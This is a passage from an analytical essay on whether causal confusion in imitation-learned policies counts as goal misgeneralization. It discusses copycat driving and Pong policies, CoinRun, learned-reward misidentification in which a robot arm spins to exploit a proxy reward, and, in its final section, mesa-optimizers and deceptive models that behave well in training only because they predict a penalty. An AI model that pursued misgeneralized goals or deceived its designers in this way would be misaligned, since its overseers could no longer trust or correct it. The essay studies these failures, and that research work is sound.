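A small calculation shows how the agent–device comparison would treat the driver. Suppose a device is a table that gives an action, "brake" or "don't brake", for each combination of pedestrian and light. The confused driver never brakes, so the light stays off, and the driver meets only two combinations, one with a pedestrian and one with an empty road. If every table is equally likely, p_dev = 1/4, because a quarter of the possible tables give "don't brake" for both. Suppose also that there are K equally likely goals and only "keep moving" would produce this behaviour. Then p_agt = 1/K.

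With more than four possible goals, the fixed rule is the better explanation and the failure is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues counted every accessible square of their grid as a possible goal, and an observer with a list that long would call the car a device. But an observer who considered only "keep moving" and "arrive safely" would get p_agt = 1/2 and call the same car an agent.

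This dependence on the observer is a known difficulty. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures depend on prior assumptions about goals and agents, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposes another formal measure, but its user must still specify a utility function, a class of utility functions, or a set of variables that the goal might concern.

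The case for calling the policy a device is simpler in Pong if the policy learned to repeat its last action, as the experiment was designed to make it do. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, describe causal confusion as learning to predict each action purely from earlier ones. The tables that Orseau and colleagues use for devices can easily represent a rule that repeats the last action, because that action is one of the tables' inputs. However, de Haan and colleagues reported the Pong policy's reward, not its trajectories, so readers can't calculate p_agt and p_dev from the paper.

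Descriptions of other copycats mostly suggest that they lost competence. In 2020 experiments by Wen and colleagues, a simulated walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some simulated cheetahs never started moving. A copycat car that meets a pedestrian usually brakes late or not at all, according to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022). But copycats can keep some skill. On Atari games with the previous action on the screen, the KAIST and Microsoft group's plain clones typically scored well above random play, though that doesn't show that they were competently pursuing a different goal.

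The broader definition supports the precursor claim better. Shah and colleagues count a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow in the picture as a case of goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" as the unintended goal. By that standard, "brake when the light is on" may also be a goal, and the driver fulfils it perfectly. But because the light never comes on during the drive, the behaviour fits the trivial goal of never braking equally well. Switching the light on by hand could show which goal the driver has. To count as goal misgeneralization, the driver would also need to keep some visible ability, such as steering well. The driving example is only an illustration, so there are no results to settle either question. In Pong, the candidate goal is to repeat the action shown by a digit on the screen, which is hard to count as a non-trivial task.

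Shah and colleagues include the snow example, taken from a 2016 paper, and a 2018 skin-lesion classifier that responded to rulers in photographs. If the 2019 policies qualify as goal misgeneralization because they relied on a cue, these older classifiers qualify too, and causal confusion is no longer special as a precursor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, by contrast, regard goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning but concerned with shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies, such as the copycat.

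### Was the intended ability present?

The 2019 results meet the quick-tuning requirement only if a confused policy was already close to doing the intended task. De Haan and colleagues provide some evidence for this with a masked network that they trained on many subsets of the input. In Pong, the network did no better than the confounded policy when it received every variable, but with the mask that the search selected, the same weights matched the unconfounded policy. Choosing a mask meant setting 30 switches without training the network further, so the network already had the ability to play well.

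The ordinary confounded clone may never have learned to follow the ball properly, since it always received its full input, whereas the masked network had practised with random parts missing, including the previous action. A mask also removes the misleading input without changing how the policy responds to it, so one could equally say that the setting had changed. The search for a mask used the true returns from trial episodes to identify which masks served the intended task.

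DAgger's results on Hopper are less encouraging because it needed tens of thousands of expert labels, which is hardly quick tuning. However, the definition compares tuning with learning from scratch, and the 2019 paper doesn't make that comparison. A direct test would be to briefly retrain the ordinary clone on situations where the previous action is misleading, then compare it with a new network trained on the same examples.

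### Two claims to be first

Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as "the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization". The 2019 paper does not undermine this claim under their definition, because a policy that repeats its last action is better described as a device than as an agent. The claim is weaker under the broader definition, but the older image classifiers would already undermine it without the 2019 policies. Langosco and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that theirs are the first explicit examples in deep reinforcement learning systems. The 2019 policies are not a counterexample to that claim because they learned by imitation.

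Shah and colleagues say that they were the first to apply the idea of goal misgeneralization to agent-induced shifts. De Haan and colleagues had already described such shifts in 2019, as had earlier work on imitation learning. But the 2019 paper did not apply the idea of goal misgeneralization to them, so the claim holds as worded.

Their examples also differ from the 2019 ones in what causes the shift. Besides Monster Gridworld, they describe an agent that earns reward by chopping trees and keeps learning as it acts. Once it becomes good at chopping, it usually clears all the trees, and new ones grow very slowly. In both gridworlds, the agent's skill changes its surroundings, whereas the confused driver reaches unfamiliar situations because it fails to brake.

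## How alignment writers connect the two

The researchers who established goal misgeneralization as a topic did not build on the 2019 paper. Langosco and colleagues do not cite it, and neither do Shah and colleagues. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the Langosco paper, does not cite it either. That version uses the term "objective robustness failure" for what the later version calls goal misgeneralization.

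Koch and colleagues connected goal misgeneralization to spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but break elsewhere. They pointed to research on training models to rely on causes that stay the same across environments. In their view, a model that has learned a spurious correlation may become less competent in a new setting, or may stay competent but pursue the wrong objective. Later arguments that draw on de Haan's 2019 paper mostly build on this idea.

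### From hidden causes to wrong goals

In 2022, some alignment writers argued that causal confusion might be a basic limitation of large models, including language models. Like a driving model trained by imitation, these models learn by reducing their average prediction error on a fixed dataset, without acting in the world.

The argument's next premise is that such datasets leave out some of the influences on what they record. For example, someone wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny, and a model sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. With invented numbers, suppose that half of all days are sunny. On sunny days, the person wears shorts 80% of the time and buys ice cream 80% of the time. On other days, the figures are 20% and 10%. Once the weather is fixed, clothing makes no difference to the purchases. Writing w for the weather,

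P(ice cream | shorts) = Σ_w P(ice cream | w) P(w | shorts) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 66%.

On days without shorts, the figure is 24%, so shorts are a useful predictor. But if the model hands the person a pair of shorts to put on, the shorts no longer carry any information about the weather:

P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = Σ_w P(ice cream | w) P(w) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 45%.

Handing over trousers would also give 45%. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 66% more precise. In a cloudier city, where one day in ten is sunny, the corresponding figure is about 32%. A model that trains on both cities and can't tell them apart will produce a number in between, which is wrong for both.

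The last premise is that people will use these predictors to make decisions, so the models' own actions will break the correlations. A model that merely makes bad predictions in the new situation has lost capability, but if the confusion concerns its goal, the model may competently bring about changes that do nothing for the intended reward.

The shorts example could involve either a false belief or a wrong goal. If the model's goal is to sell ice cream and it falsely believes that handing out shorts will raise sales, it should stop once it sees that sales have not risen, but if it has come to value shorts themselves, it will continue. The distinction matters because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out, a better understanding of the world usually helps with false beliefs but can make the problem of a wrong goal worse.

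The theoretical part of this argument is sound, but it doesn't describe the 2019 experiments. The sun is a hidden confounder, whereas de Haan's policies could see everything that had influenced the expert. The sun example is closer to the case of the driver who has heard a forecast of ice that the imitator has not. A hidden confounder doesn't explain why training settled on the wrong rule for the brake-light driver when a correct one was available.

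### Would larger models grow out of it?

Critics of the argument replied that text contains a lot of information about causes. Books explain that correlation is not causation and that the moon causes the tides, and most people learn science from books rather than experiments. A model that has learned this could plausibly work out what will happen when it starts to act. Defenders accepted that models would learn to talk about causes but doubted that they would reason about them robustly. The two sides also debated whether solving mathematical word problems was good evidence of robust reasoning. Language models have since become far better at mathematics, which makes the defenders' doubt harder to sustain. But a model can explain a causal relation correctly and still rely on a different cue when it acts.

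DeepMind researchers (2022) gave a small example of this gap. They prompted the language model Gopher with a few worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression contained two unknown letters, so each example included questions about their values before the answer. When an expression contained no unknowns, Gopher still produced a redundant question. *More Examples of Goal Misgeneralization* notes that this involved no reinforcement learning. Gopher had been trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic, but the examples did not distinguish "ask when something is missing" from "ask before answering".

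Another objection is that larger models should keep the causal structure and discard the shallow patterns, or at least learn both and remain uncertain between them. Prediction rewards compression, and one causal rule that explains clothing, weather and purchases together compresses the data better than a separate rule for each coincidence. Defenders replied that a model trained on static data can infer possible hidden variables but cannot confirm them. One critic had cited Gregor Mendel, who worked out that inherited factors exist without ever seeing them. But Mendel could test his ideas by breeding pea plants, which a model learning from recordings cannot do.

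That reply is right about what data can prove, but a model can act well on a good guess, and how often compression supplies one is an empirical question. The objection also has a weakness, because it assumes that training penalizes a model for keeping the spurious pattern. In Pong, the previous action lowered the prediction error, so training favored using it.

### Can fine-tuning correct the confusion?

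Both sides agreed that developers would fine-tune large models after initial training, and the defenders considered the effect of fine-tuning the most important open question. If it can override spurious correlations a model has already learned, causal confusion is temporary.

Some results gave grounds for optimism. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) showed that image classifiers that rely on the background have often learned good features of the object too. Retraining only the final layer, on a small set of images in which object and background were not correlated, was enough to make the classifiers use those features. Similarly, the masked Pong network in the 2019 paper already had an ability that the right mask brought out. But both fixes required information that broke the correlation, which came from balanced images for the classifiers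 and true returns for the Pong network. Fine-tuning on data with the same correlation doesn't push the model to stop relying on it, and fine-tuning in a new environment may just teach the model that environment's correlations. The model's own actions might also change its circumstances faster than anyone can retrain it.

### Is goal misgeneralization a direct consequence?

Giulio Starace's 2023 University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, makes the stronger claim that goal misgeneralization is "a direct consequence of causal confusion", citing the 2019 paper for the latter. Starace suggests that the wrong goal emerges when the misleading variable is easier to learn than the true cause.

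CoinRun fits this description well. Touching the coin produced the reward, reaching the right-hand end of the level only coincided with it, and moving right is simple to learn. Koch and colleagues had already listed simplicity among the factors that make an agent more likely to learn a proxy, along with how often the proxy provides feedback and how easy it is to predict. But ease of learning can't be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents differing only in their random seeds could prefer different colours.

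Another of Koch's experiments is a harder case for Starace. In it, an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up one key per chest. The team trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

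Keys cause chests to open, so they are not a nuisance variable here, and an agent that understood the maze perfectly would still collect some. This agent's mistake was to keep collecting them when there was nothing left to open. Saying that it misidentified the cause of its reward, because only the chests give reward directly, stretches causal confusion to cover every case in which an agent values a means for its own sake. Koch's comparison with human evolution has the same difficulty, because a taste for high-calorie food did once help people survive, though it leads to obesity now that such food is plentiful.

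Causal confusion does not always lead to goal misgeneralization, since copycat policies are causally confused and often simply fail. Starace's more careful claim, that causal confusion *may* lead to goal misgeneralization, is easier to defend. The evidence so far suggests that causal confusion is one way an agent can learn a wrong goal, but goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to have learned abilities that still work in a new setting.

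Starace's definition makes causal confusion look more closely linked to goal misgeneralization than Langosco's does. Under it, a failure is goal misgeneralization if a policy told to do one task does better at another. A car that is told to drive safely but never brakes could therefore qualify if "keep moving" is on the list of tasks, whether or not the car resembles an agent in any way.

### Intervention, diversity and better instructions

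If causal confusion does contribute to wrong goals, remedies for it should help with that problem too. Starace distinguishes three remedies: intervening to find the true causes, as the 2019 paper did; making the training data more varied; and specifying the task more clearly.

Researchers can use intervention without knowing in advance which cue is misleading, but they need an expert or a reward, and a safe place to run candidate policies that may fail. Starace expects intervention to become less practical as researchers rely more on fixed datasets.

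Training on varied data doesn't require such a search. If someone knows which correlation to break, adding a few levels with the coin in a different place can be enough. Without that knowledge, adding more data may leave the correlation intact, as a million more hours of driving would if every car's brake lights worked.

Starace prefers better specification, and in particular instructions in natural language. A reward is a single number, and many tasks can produce the same number, so the agent may learn the wrong one. The thesis puts this in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If N is the task someone has in mind, N_R its expression as a reward and N_L its expression in language, Starace expects

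H(N_R) < H(N_L) ≤ H(N),

so that language loses less of the original meaning.

However, ambiguity depends on H(N | N_L), the uncertainty about the task that remains once the agent has read the instruction, and entropy by itself doesn't measure this. H(N | N_L) is zero if each sentence belongs to only one task. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks and four equally likely ways to phrase each. The task has an entropy of 1 bit, but the instruction has an entropy of 3 bits because there are eight possible sentences, and the extra two bits describe only the wording. The second inequality therefore fails.

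An agent can also learn the wrong meaning of a clear instruction. If it is told to "collect the coin" only in levels where the coin is at the right-hand end, it can learn that the phrase means "run right". To avoid this, it must already understand "coin" from elsewhere, or train on levels where "collect the coin" and "run right" require different actions. Better instructions therefore need varied experience to work, either in the present task or in earlier training. They would do little for the cloned driver, because each frame already came with the correct action.

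### A confused reward, competently pursued

Between the copycat and the coin-ignoring agent is a case in which one part of a system is confused and another part is competent. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied agents whose reward comes from comparisons between pairs of recorded behaviours. A network r learns to score each recording so that the probability of preferring B to A is

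P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise r. The team generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so they could check the outcome. They used 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. Each pair of figures below lists the policy trained on the learned reward first and a policy trained on the true reward second.

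| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

The reaching policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward gave it more than ten times the score of the policy that usually reached the target, so its low success rate was not a failure to optimise. In the feeding task, nearly all recordings showed the spoon in front of the patient's face. If the spoon is d centimetres in front of the mouth and the true reward is −|d|, a learned reward of −d ranks all such recordings correctly. But it gives +10 to a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth and only zero to a spoon at the mouth, and the trained robot did move the spoon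 towards the back of the head.

Nuisance variables also hurt performance. In the reaching task, the joint angles and speeds had no bearing on the true reward, and removing them from the reward network's input drastically improved the resulting policy. Performance fell almost in proportion to how many of them the team left in. As in the 2019 paper, held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of how a policy would perform once it acted, because optimisation took the policy to situations that the comparisons did not cover.

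Tien and colleagues nevertheless distinguish their result from goal misgeneralization, which they take to assume that the true reward is present throughout training. Langosco's agent learned the wrong goal even though it was correctly rewarded for every coin, whereas Tien's spinning arm learned to maximise an incorrect reward, so its policy's failure is a specification error.

The classification changes if one treats the reward network and the policy as one system. The comparisons were correct, the reward network learned a proxy from them, and the policy pursued that proxy skilfully. This case is much closer to goal misgeneralization than a cloned policy is, because the causal confusion is in the part that determines the goal. It is also the best experimental support for the 2022 argument that confusion about a goal produces competent but misdirected behaviour. The experiments used networks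 with no prior training, so they are weaker evidence about the reward models that developers build from large language models.

### Inner alignment

Some of the interest in goal misgeneralization comes from a more specific worry set out by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training is a search for a model that scores well on some objective. For certain tasks, the best model may itself search, as a chess program does when it compares possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search a mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training objective. A mismatch might go unnoticed until the two objectives require different actions.

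Koch and colleagues name this work as their main inspiration but study something broader. They say a system has a "behavioural objective" whenever describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does, whether or not the system represents the objective internally. A mesa-optimizer that competently pursues the wrong objective is a special case of what they study. The definition by Shah and colleagues doesn't require an internal goal either. So an example of goal misgeneralization isn't necessarily an example of mesa-optimization, and CoinRun alone doesn't show that the agent searches for ways to move right.

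Cloned policies give even less reason to infer an internal search. A system with an internal objective should change its actions when a different route leads to the same result. A copycat policy repeats its last action whether or not this achieves anything, and it needs only a few connections from input to output to do so. Its reliance on a cue is evidence about which inputs affect its actions, but showing that it also represents an outcome and selects actions to reach it would take more experiments.

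Deception requires still more. DeepMind contrasts an intended model, which does what its designers want, with a deceptive model, which pursues an undesired goal but is capable enough to predict that it will be penalised for acting against its designers' intentions. Both behave identically in training. A driver who watches the road and one who copies the brake light also behave almost identically in training, which helps explain why alignment writers find the 2019 paper suggestive. But the deceptive model behaves well because it predicts a penalty, while the brake-light driver has no model of its training, hides nothing, and applies the same rule on the recordings and on the road.
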